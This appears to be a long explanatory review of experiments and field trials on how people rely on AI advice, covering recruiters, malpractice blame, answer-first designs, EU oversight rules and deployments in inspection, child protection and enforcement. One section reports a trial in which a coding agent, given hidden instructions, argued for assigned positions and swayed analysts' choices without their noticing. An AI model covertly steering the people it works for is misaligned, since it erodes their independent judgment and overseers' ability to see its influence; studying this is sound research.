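In Dell'Acqua's model, errors are most common when the AI is good but not perfect. This result is easy to get because the model assumes that a recruiter who investigates never makes a mistake. An AI can then save time but can't improve on the recruiter's best work. For the same reason, recruiters who underrate the AI make better decisions. Dell'Acqua notes that if investigation were imperfect, a moderately accurate AI could still lower accuracy, but a very accurate one would raise it above the level without AI.

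Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters for an hour each, at their usual rates (about $40 on average) plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 résumés for a software job and judged only the candidates' mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the résumés from an international survey of adult skills, which supplied each candidate's true test score. One group had no AI. The others each had an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and their instructions gave its accuracy. The first 12 résumés were practice with feedback, and the last 32 counted.

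Recruiters without an AI were right 72.3% of the time. The 85% accurate system raised this by about two percentage points and the 75% accurate system by about three. If the two systems were equally helpful, a difference that large would arise by chance about half the time. The less accurate system had a clearer advantage on a ten-point score that also reflected recruiters' confidence. It raised that score by about 0.3, compared with 0.1 for the more accurate system, though this difference was of borderline statistical significance.

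Recruiters with no AI spent about 20 seconds on each résumé. Those with the 85% system took about as long, while those with the 75% system took nine or ten seconds longer. The evidence that a mediocre AI makes people work longer is therefore clearer than the evidence that a good one makes them careless. Recruiters with the 75% system did not open significantly more sections of the résumés, so they may have spent the additional time weighing up advice they doubted.

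Over-reliance also can't explain the disappointing results with the 85% system. A recruiter who accepted all its advice would have been right about 85% of the time, but recruiters who had it were right about 74% of the time, so their overrides did more harm than good. Even recruiters with the near-perfect system were right only about 85% of the time. Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may need a lower-quality AI to get the best from people and AI together, but in this task the firm would have done better still by accepting all of the 85% system's advice.

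More experienced recruiters benefited more from the 75%-accurate system and less from the near-perfect one. Dell'Acqua attributes this to their being more willing to think for themselves, which helps when the AI is often wrong but hurts when it is nearly always right.

Later evidence gives more support to the idea that effort responds to incentives than to the idea that a better AI lowers accuracy. Holstein's dynamic-bonus group accepted the AI's answer on 10% of photographs that carried a bonus and 45% of those that didn't. The ChatBench data described earlier show no loss of accuracy with a better AI.

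### From online payments to salaried work

Many of these experiments pay online workers small sums for a few minutes' work. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies in which such workers made decisions with an AI. Of the 88 papers that described the payment, 41 mentioned only a flat sum, and researchers rarely explained how they chose the amount. Kaur and colleagues warn that money can replace the apparent stakes of the decision as the main motive. A participant who plays a judge for a flat $2.50 loses nothing by jailing the wrong person, and finishes sooner by accepting whatever the AI recommends.

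Holstein's formula shows how much the size of a payment could matter. Ten seconds of effort at £10.80 an hour is worth 3p. If a right answer earns 6p and a wrong one costs nothing, saving that effort justifies accepting advice from an AI that is 50 percentage points less accurate than the worker. The justified gap shrinks to half a percentage point if a right answer earns £6. Holstein's baseline participants were more diligent than this calculation implies, since they chose about half the categories themselves for 6p each.

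Salaried employees' pay usually doesn't change with each answer, so they may have even less financial reason to check. But they may care about a patient, take pride in their work or fear dismissal. Experiments that pay online participants small amounts could therefore overstate or understate how common over-reliance is at work. The review by Kaur and colleagues can't show which, because it left out studies that used only employees or students.

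Dell'Acqua's recruiters were closer to ordinary staff, because they were professionals doing familiar work at their normal rates and the job advertisement mentioned possible further work. But they had no manager or colleagues to answer to.

### Blame as an incentive

Doctors who use AI advice also have to consider how a court would judge them if a patient were harmed. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment on this question with a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer and an AI that recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times higher. The doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same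 decision, on a scale from 1 to 7 where higher ratings mean less blame.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

| Who judged | AI advised standard dose, doctor followed | AI advised standard dose, doctor overrode | AI advised unusual dose, doctor followed | AI advised unusual dose, doctor overrode |
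|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

When the AI recommended standard care, all four groups judged the doctor more harshly for overriding it than for following it. When it recommended the unusual dose, the 2020 sample slightly favoured following it, and the later samples showed no significant difference. Overriding the AI therefore didn't reliably protect the doctor, even when it meant giving standard care.

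A doctor who overrides standard advice also gives an unusual dose, so participants had two possible reasons to blame the doctor. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates these reasons. In the 2020 sample, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it hadn't. For the unusual dose, the scores were 5.09 and 3.87. In both cases, the score was 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose. Among US adults in 2023, the difference was only 0.42 points. Attitudes may have changed, but the samples and the wording of the question also differed.

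These ratings compare doctors who followed bad advice with doctors who rejected good advice. They support the assumption behind the economic models' blame threshold, that a wrong override can bring more blame than a wrong acceptance. They don't show how much more, because a difference on a seven-point scale doesn't translate into a difference in verdicts or damages. Tobia and colleagues also point out that liability depends on the chance of harm as well as the blame that follows, so a doctor who is confident the AI's advice would injure the patient may still reduce their legal risk by rejecting it.

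Radiologists can face blame for missing something an AI found. In 2025 Bernstein and co-authors told more than 1,300 people about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing an abnormality the AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. According to AZmed, a vendor of radiology AI, 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable for missing the bleed if the AI had found it, compared with 50.0% if the AI had missed it too. The figures for the cancer were 78.7% and 63.5%.

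Participants judged the radiologist less severely when they knew the AI's error rates, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reported. In the brain-bleed case, AZmed reports a fall from 72.9% to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. A hospital that records its system's false alarms could therefore make reasonable overrides easier to defend, although a very low false-alarm rate might have the opposite effect.

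The way a radiologist works with the AI also affects blame. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up experiment in which the AI flagged a scan and the radiologist wrongly found no bleed. 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault if they had read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if they had read it twice. But a second reading takes time, and hospitals often buy these systems to save time. AJMC (2026) notes that it is also unclear whether a second reading would reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality.

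In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey of radiologists who read scans remotely, 21 of 65 reported concern about legal exposure when overriding the AI. The mock-juror experiments measured only how other people judge a doctor, so they don't show how often such concern changes a doctor's decision.

### Careers and repeated work

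*Performance Incentives with Multiple Instruments* (Madsen, Williams and Skrzypacz, 2025) offers a theoretical explanation for why organisations commonly use career incentives, such as promotion, and relatively rarely use performance pay. In its model, the best scheme withholds prizes such as promotions after failure and grants extra ones after success, possibly with a cash bonus. If real firms work this way, experiments that pay a bonus of a few pence test the less common kind of incentive.

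A career could push an operator in either direction. Someone hoping for promotion might override the AI to show skill, as in the model of reputational algorithm aversion, or follow it to avoid a mistake that is hard to defend. Holstein's participants had no such reputation to protect, since they typically finished in 12 minutes and then left. (Peer ranking of clinicians, which does put reputation at stake, comes up later in the rollout in Kenyan clinics.)

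A single session is also too short to show how repetition might change behaviour. Staff who face the same bonus every day have time to find ways around it, and managers have time to notice. Checking may become a habit or lapse into a formality, as it may have done for the doctors in Birmingham.

Mock jurors also judge a single case in which a patient has already been harmed. An employer can look at hundreds of cases and, if it keeps records, could credit the operator for overrides that prevented harm.

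## Experiments on the order of steps and the final say

A firm can change how its staff work with an AI without changing their pay or who is blamed for mistakes. It can decide whether operators commit to an answer before they see the AI's, and how much they may change the result.

### How much control people keep

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, paid people to forecast students' percentile ranks on a standardised test. Participants chose between using their own forecasts and using those of a statistical model, knowing that the model was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten points.

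The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In a second experiment, about 70% of participants chose the model whether they could move its forecasts by ten points, five or two, compared with 47% of those who could change nothing. A two-point adjustment barely changes a forecast, so a firm can allow it with almost no loss of accuracy. Participants who could adjust the model also made smaller errors on average, because more of them used it and it forecast better than most people. The method works best when the output is a number, because a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release a defendant, can't be adjusted slightly.

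Unlimited control also attracts people to an algorithm, but they may then use it badly. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), 300 people played firms that competed on price in pairs. Each firm charged between 0 and 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper one if its price was 4 or less. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120 a round, but if one cut its price to 3, it took all the customers and earned 180.

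The pricing algorithm had learned to charge 4 as long as its rival did, and to charge 1 in the round after being undercut. If the rival also charged 1 in that round, the algorithm went back to 4. Undercutting therefore earned the rival 180 + 30 = 210 over two rounds, while cooperating earned it 240.

A third of the participants had no algorithm. Another third could let the algorithm set all their prices for a whole game of many rounds, and the rest could adopt it as an adviser and enter a different price whenever they liked. More people adopted the algorithm when they could override it. But adoption fell in both groups over five games, so a firm that measures adoption only at launch may overestimate lasting use.

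Participants also repeatedly overrode the algorithm and undercut its prices, which Normann and colleagues identify as a main reason prices fell. By the last game, prices were lower in both groups with access to the algorithm than in the group without it, which was good for customers and bad for the firms. The right to override made people more willing to adopt the algorithm, but it also let them break up the cooperation that made it profitable.

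Software can also leave some decisions entirely to the operator. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) asked online participants to make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions and randomly varied how the software chose its recommendations. Participants did best with a version built on the assumption that advice would sway them only when they were unsure. With it, they outperformed both people without advice and the best algorithm alone.

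To design such a system, a firm has to know where its staff go wrong without advice. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore propose training the system on people's mistakes as well as on the outcomes it is meant to predict. Shadow mode is one way to collect the necessary records.

Few earlier experiments found that people and AI did better together than either did alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them tended to improve accuracy where people had been better than the AI, and to reduce it where the AI had been better.

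Newer AI systems are more accurate than the ones in those experiments, so the AI alone probably outperforms the person on more tasks today. Leaving the final say with the operator would then reduce accuracy more often, unless the operator has information that the AI lacks.

### Answering before seeing the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", their term for ways of making people think before they accept an AI's answer. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and was right about three-quarters of the time. One design asked participants for their own answer before showing the AI's suggestion. Another made them wait for the suggestion, and a third made them click to see it.

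Participants with these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than participants who immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation or a statement of the AI's confidence. They still followed some wrong suggestions, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. The main comparison grouped the three designs together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of answering first.

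Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, isolated the effect of the order of steps with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Answering first may therefore replace some over-reliance with under-reliance. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the AI is right and how serious each kind of error is.

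Experiments on the order of steps can also reach opposite conclusions because they count over-reliance differently. Suppose an AI gives wrong advice in 20 cases, each with two possible answers. Operators who see the advice from the start get ten wrong, or 50%. Operators who answer first get 12 right and eight wrong, then abandon three of their right answers after seeing the advice.

| Way of counting | Cases | Over-reliance when people answer first |
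|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the wrong advice | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Right first answers abandoned for the wrong advice | 3 of 12 | 25% |

Compared with the 50% for operators who saw the advice from the start, the first figure (55%) suggests that answering first slightly increases over-reliance, and the second suggests that answering first halves it. The first figure includes eight errors that operators had already made before they saw the AI's advice. The second leaves those out, but nobody can calculate it for operators who saw the advice from the start, because they never gave a first answer. The fair comparison is therefore 50% with 55%, even though it counts as over-reliance some errors that the AI didn't cause.

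The effect may also depend on how seriously people take the first step. Staff who are in a hurry and know the AI's answer is coming may enter their own without much thought. Even a careful first answer doesn't prevent the double counting described earlier if the operator and the AI make the same mistake.

Showing a second opinion along with the AI's advice has a similar drawback. In three experiments reported in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who always saw both followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often, whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. When people could choose when to ask for another person's opinion, they sometimes followed wrong advice less often without rejecting right advice more often. A firm might therefore do better to make second opinions easy to request than to attach one to every case.

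More detail about an AI's answer doesn't necessarily help people spot its mistakes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars. An AI combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on the car's specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. The combined advice was right 75% of the time whether the assessments agreed or conflicted, so agreement didn't make it more likely to be right.

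People who saw the two assessments agree still followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing them conflict did not change what people did. Outside an experiment, an answer is often more reliable when two kinds of evidence agree, so the participants may have applied a sensible habit in a setting designed to make it fail. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining what a conflict means for the system's reliability.

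People may need the most help when the AI is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions that an AI had answered with low confidence. Seeing the AI's two leading answers made people considerably more accurate on the 46 questions it had got right, but gave no meaningful gain on the 76 it had got wrong. The paper calls this over-reliance, but a display that helps on some questions and does no measurable harm on the rest is still useful, even if it doesn't help people catch the AI's errors.

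### Choices with no right answer

All these experiments on the order of steps used tasks with a right answer. An analyst's work also includes choices between methods that competent colleagues might disagree about. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts still make the important decisions themselves when they hand work to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps. The company published a randomised trial of this assumption in October 2026.

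In the trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The analysts specialised in causal inference, which means working out from data what effect something has had. They had to assess whether an advisory service had made the farms in a fictional cooperative more productive, and then recommend expanding or ending the service. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4%.

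The analysts had to make four choices on the way, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists along with the final recommendation:

- They could measure productivity as yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost.
- They could compare the farms' levels of productivity, with adjustments for other differences, or compare how productivity had changed over time.
- They could assess the effect for all member farms or only for those enrolled in the service.
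- They could give every farm equal weight or give more weight to farms that produced more.

For each choice and for the recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that the agent was arguing for assigned views.

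Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time across the four analytical choices, compared with 50% expected by chance. An option's share of the choices was therefore about 72 percentage points higher when the agent favoured it than when it didn't. Herdağdelen and colleagues preregistered four tests, though the first 17 participants had already started by then, according to the German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

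| What the agent's position might influence | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The four analytical choices | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Switching away from a side already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |

The evidence for a direct effect on the final recommendation is weak. If the agent's position had no effect, a difference of 17 points or more in either direction would still arise about 7% of the time. The trial had only 50 analysts, with one recommendation each, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

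The agent could also affect the recommendation through the four earlier choices. In an unplanned analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations from the agent's assigned positions on those choices alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An analyst might therefore weigh the final recommendation carefully after the agent has already largely settled it through the choice of measure and method.

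Taking a side beforehand gave analysts limited protection against being swayed by the agent. When it argued for the other side, they switched in 60% of cases, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them. But they had taken their sides informally while working, and a firm that required people to commit first to a written answer with reasons might get a different result.

Most analysts had little chance to form their own view before hearing the agent's. According to KIberblick, the agent stated its position before the analyst did in 77% of the decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, adds that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence.

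Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The others had not necessarily forgotten or hidden its role, because people explaining why they measured yield per hectare will normally give a reason for the measure, whoever suggested it. But a manager who reads only the written justification will seldom find out that an AI supplied the argument.

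The trial probably shows stronger influence than ordinary use would, because the agent was instructed to argue for one side, the analysts were new to farming, and nearly a third of them had worked in analysis for two years or less. But an agent without such instructions isn't neutral either. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran it without an assigned position, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

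The agent also seems to have improved the work in other ways. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of analyses done without it had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The trial didn't randomly assign who worked without the agent, so the two groups may have differed in skill or effort. Still, the gap is large enough that a firm should hesitate before banning agents to protect its analysts' independence.

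Following the agent in this trial wasn't over-reliance, because both options were defensible. Benk and Sokol's objection to measuring calibration without a right answer therefore applies here. Random assignment still makes it possible to measure how much the agent's position changed what people did.

Deferring to the agent can be reasonable here. If two methods are equally good, an analyst gains little by agonising over the choice, and one who knows nothing about farming may sensibly accept the agent's suggestion. But the methods can lead to different recommendations, and a reader of the final report would want to know that. If several teams use the same agent, their results may also match only because the agent made the same choices each time. A cooperative that commissioned three separate analyses might then mistake three matching recommendations for independent agreement.

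Herdağdelen and colleagues propose remedies that include having the agent argue for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before giving its own. The trial tested neither. The radiologists' experience suggests that asking the analyst first would reduce agreement with the agent, and in this setting nobody could say that less agreement meant more mistakes.

### Thinking first takes time

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud while working with an AI agent. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a firm. The data didn't record whether anyone had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to construct a substitute measure.

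The researchers chose the task because the agent, which ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, did it badly without guidance. It labelled employees as likely leavers from certain measurements, then used the same measurements to predict the label. The resulting model appeared to be about 90% accurate but had learned nothing about who leaves. Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw. None of the 11 noticed it, including four who were experienced in data science.

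People who planned the work themselves understood it better but finished less of it. The five participants who began by exploring the data and breaking down the problem completed 18% of the required work on average, compared with 82% for the nine who began by pasting the instructions into the agent. One designer finished everything with two prompts but then couldn't explain how the model worked. Another spent the session asking the agent questions and produced almost nothing.

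Ma and colleagues scored the validity of the first group's work at 65% and the second's at 51%, a small difference given how few people took part. Four of the five who explored first were also experts, so their skill may explain both their better understanding and their way of working. The time limit probably exaggerated how much output people lost by exploring first, since the original assignment, a hiring test, gave applicants several days. But many operators work under time pressure, and they would have to give up some output to think first.

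Participants who trusted the agent more at the start were more confident in the result, but their work was no more complete or valid. Those with less data science experience tended to overestimate how closely they would supervise the agent. Seven of the 12 were less involved than they had said they would be, and none were more involved. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask workers which workflow they prefer.

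The participants also checked two pieces of work without an AI. They caught most of the errors visible in the text, but none noticed that a written interpretation contradicted the near-zero correlations beside it. Someone who reads the output before it goes out would therefore miss some errors that can be found only by comparing a claim with the evidence.

### The EU rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include many decisions about hiring, credit and access to education. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and interrupt it. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case. The system must enable them to stay aware that they may tend towards "automatically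 relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 was to apply to most of these uses from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The analysts in Anthropic's trial could reject anything the agent proposed, so they had the formal authority that Article 14 protects, but the agent often had the real authority. The trial's task was not a high-risk use under the Act, but a recruiter with an AI assistant could be in the same position when deciding which qualities to look for in a candidate. A reminder about automation bias might also fail to address the problem, because it warns people about relying too much on an output, and when both options are defensible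 there may be no error to find.

Article 14 doesn't specify whether people should form their own view before they see the system's output. Buçinca's results suggest that this step can reduce over-reliance more than an explanation does, but that users may dislike it. A company therefore has little commercial reason to add it voluntarily. The article is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But if both see the system's match before they look at the face, it can sway them in the same direction.

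## Field trials in inspection, child protection, retail and enforcement

Field trials test decision support in real workplaces, where staff have their own sources of information and several goals to balance. Five trials offer evidence on who should make the final decision, but each varied something different, and only the trial at a car-parts retailer directly tested the right to override the tool.

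| Setting | What the trial varied | Who had the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant inspections in Boston | Whether inspectors or an algorithm put a restaurant on the list | Inspectors |
| Car-parts retailer in the US | Whether buyers' overrides took effect | Buyers in some stores, software in others |
| Child protection in Colorado | Whether staff could see a risk score | Staff |
| Environmental enforcement in Peru | Whether managers or an algorithm assigned cases, and whether cases showed suggested dates | Managers for some analysts, an algorithm for others |
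| Alibaba's warehouses in China | Whether packing instructions allowed for workers' habits | Workers, in practice |

### What overrides cost

Boston aims to inspect every restaurant twice a year, but its 20 to 30 inspectors don't have time, so they must choose which ones to visit. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a pilot from early 2016 in which the city tried two algorithms for finding restaurants with health violations. One ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. The other was a machine-learning model that also used reviews and other data from Yelp.

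Every two weeks, inspectors listed the restaurants they intended to visit. The city added the restaurants that each algorithm ranked highest, shuffled the list and asked inspectors to work down it. The city told inspectors that its data team had added some restaurants, but not that the additions came from an algorithm.

An earlier draft by the same team, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, reports the results in points, with each violation counting for one, two or five depending on its severity. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked in their top 20 averaged 6.8 points, compared with 11.7 for those that only the simple algorithm had ranked that highly and 11.8 for those that only the sophisticated one had. The Yelp data therefore seems to have added little, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference of about four points in either direction.

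Inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked highly, but less than 30% of those that only one of the algorithms had. The draft's figures allow a rough estimate of what this cost the city, if the restaurants that inspectors skipped were as dirty as similar ones they visited:

| Restaurants visited | Average points per visit |
|---|---|
| Those the inspectors actually chose | 9.2 |
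| A random selection from the whole list | 10.3 |
| Only those that at least one algorithm had ranked highly | 13.0 |

By this estimate, inspectors' departures from the list reduced the gain by about one point per visit. The list itself reduced it by more than twice as much, because over two-fifths of the list consisted of restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly. The city needed those restaurants to compare the methods, but an inspector who followed the list perfectly would have captured less than a third of the possible gain.

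Kim and colleagues conclude that the better predictions did not lead to better decisions. That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because inspectors visited 57 restaurants that only one of the algorithms had ranked highly, and these had more violations than the restaurants the inspectors chose themselves.

Inspectors most often said they departed from the list because it ignored travel distance, but they often passed over a restaurant on an algorithm's list that was closer than the one they visited next. The restaurants they preferred did not have more serious violations and had waited only slightly longer for an inspection, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Inspectors may have relied on rules of thumb, such as expecting more violations at older businesses. The restaurants they ranked highly had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the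 two algorithms' choices.

Counting violations also leaves out some things a city might care about. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019), in *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?*, found that both algorithms were more likely than inspectors to prioritise restaurants serving ethnic cuisine. Some inspection departments are wary of such targeting. The researchers caution that their results don't mean the inspectors made poor decisions. A record of past violations may also partly reflect how strict the previous inspector was.

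Kim and colleagues also interviewed 55 inspection departments, all of which gave inspectors considerable discretion. In the earlier draft, which covers 29 departments, more than 70% rated this discretion as highly important. One manager said an inspector would know to visit restaurants near a baseball stadium as the season approached, while software might not recommend it. Two departments said discretion helped prevent burnout or keep inspectors satisfied with their jobs, which a count of violations wouldn't measure. But discretion also let staff ignore the software entirely. In one department, 39% of the 36 inspectors never used the software's recommendations, and Boston eventually abandoned its own programme.

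The Boston pilot always left the final say with inspectors, so it can't show how they would have behaved without it. A US car-parts retailer came closer to testing this. Its software flagged slow-selling products for removal from particular stores, and the buyers who chose the stock rejected more than half of its suggestions. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) compared stores where these overrides took effect with randomly selected stores where the retailer ignored them. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

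For new products, however, George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that buyers' overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. New products have little sales history for software to learn from, but buyers can ask suppliers about them. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts from a dealer, who orders them from the manufacturer, so manufacturers see the demand for a part before other retailers do. Most of the retailer's products were mature or declining, so the losses on those outweighed the gains on new ones.

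A retailer could therefore assign the decision right by product type. Suppose new products bring in a tenth of its profit. Overrides on those products would add about 2.3% to total profit, so an overall loss of 5.77% would mean that overrides on other products reduced total profit by about 8.1%. The retailer would do best to accept overrides only on new products. Kushwaha and Kesavan also considered having buyers choose which products to stock and letting the algorithm distribute them among stores.

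The trial measured the value of the overrides over 12 months. It doesn't show whether buyers would keep asking suppliers for information if the retailer permanently ignored their overrides. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who can be overruled has less reason to investigate.

### What people knew and the software did not

Child-protection staff in a Colorado county successfully used a tool that they were free to ignore. Teams of about six met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate after calls to a hotline. The tool scored each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of entering foster care within two years. It based the score mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the latest call.

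In the trial reported in *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned whether staff could see the scores of 4,681 children. Staff did not have to look at the scores, but they recorded them in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where scores were available. Among children referred in the first year, hospital visits for injuries fell from 0.21 to 0.15 per child, or by 29%. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error is compatible with a reduction of between about 6% and 51%.

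Staff seem to have achieved this by choosing better which families to investigate, not by following the scores more closely. They investigated about 30% of families with or without the tool, and did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the tool, compared with 6% when it didn't. Children whom staff decided not to investigate also suffered less harm afterwards, though the evidence for this is weaker.

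Grimon and Mills think the score let staff spend less effort piecing together a family's history and more on how the new allegation fitted into it. With the tool, meeting notes were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and were also more likely to include timing words such as "new" or "prior". The reductions in harm were concentrated in complex cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. This explanation is less certain than the fall in injuries, because the researchers chose the word categories to fit their theory after two more general analyses of the notes found no pattern.

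Discretion was useful here because the score left out the caller's allegation. A child with no history of contact with the authorities could receive a low score even if the caller clearly alleged sexual abuse, which state law requires staff to investigate. Another child might have a long history and a high score when the latest call described nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect.

The score may also have corrected errors by staff. Without it, they were far more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores, but the rates were about the same when staff had the score. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

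The trial could not legally include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed that no child would have been harmed by missing an investigation that staff had chosen to make. This assumption favours the algorithm, but staff with the tool still did slightly better than the algorithm alone for plausible benefits of an investigation, though the difference was within the margin of error. Grimon and Mills also considered making investigations compulsory for every child with a score of 20, which would have increased the number of investigations by a fifth. The benefit would have been modest at most, because staff with the tool were already finding many of the children at greatest risk.

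Managers at Peru's environmental enforcement agency had information that its case-assignment algorithm lacked. The agency's legal analysts prepare cases against firms, and each case expires if the agency takes too long. In 2023 the agency hired dozens of temporary analysts to clear a backlog and introduced an algorithm to assign cases in place of managers. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) compared 39 analysts who received cases from their managers with 56 who received them from the algorithm.

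Analysts finished 44% of the manager-assigned cases by the end of the year, compared with 38% of those the algorithm assigned. After adjusting for differences between analysts and between cases, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the algorithm reduced timely completion by five percentage points, though the evidence is borderline (p = 0.07). They found no significant change in fines or in the number or outcome of appeals.

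The algorithm shuffled the cases in each economic sector, divided them evenly among analysts and worked out which ones each analyst had time to handle. It repeated this 100 times, and the agency used the allocation with the most cases due to finish by the end of the year. The calculation allowed more time for complex cases but did not factor in which analysts were good at them. The agency had not yet hired 34 of the analysts when it ran the algorithm.

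Managers tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts, whose cases were about 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than those of less experienced analysts. When the algorithm assigned the work, the difference was only three points, which could easily be chance.

A made-up example shows why this could matter. Suppose an experienced analyst finishes 60% of complex cases and 70% of simple ones on time, while a newcomer finishes 20% of complex cases and 60% of simple ones. They have ten cases of each kind to divide. If the experienced analyst takes all the complex cases and the newcomer all the simple ones, they finish 6 + 6 = 12 on time. If each takes five of both kinds, the experienced analyst finishes 3 + 3.5 and the newcomer 1 + 3, for a total of 10.5. The even split produces a lower total, though it looks fairer, because it gives five complex cases to the newcomer, who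 will probably finish only one of them on time.

The Peruvian results broadly fit this explanation. The algorithm reduced the share of cases completed on time by less than one percentage point for simple cases and by more than nine for complex ones. But this difference was not statistically significant in another version of the analysis. Experienced analysts were also no more likely than others to finish their cases on time overall, after adjustment for other factors. Poor matching is therefore a plausible cause of the delay, but the trial doesn't establish it.

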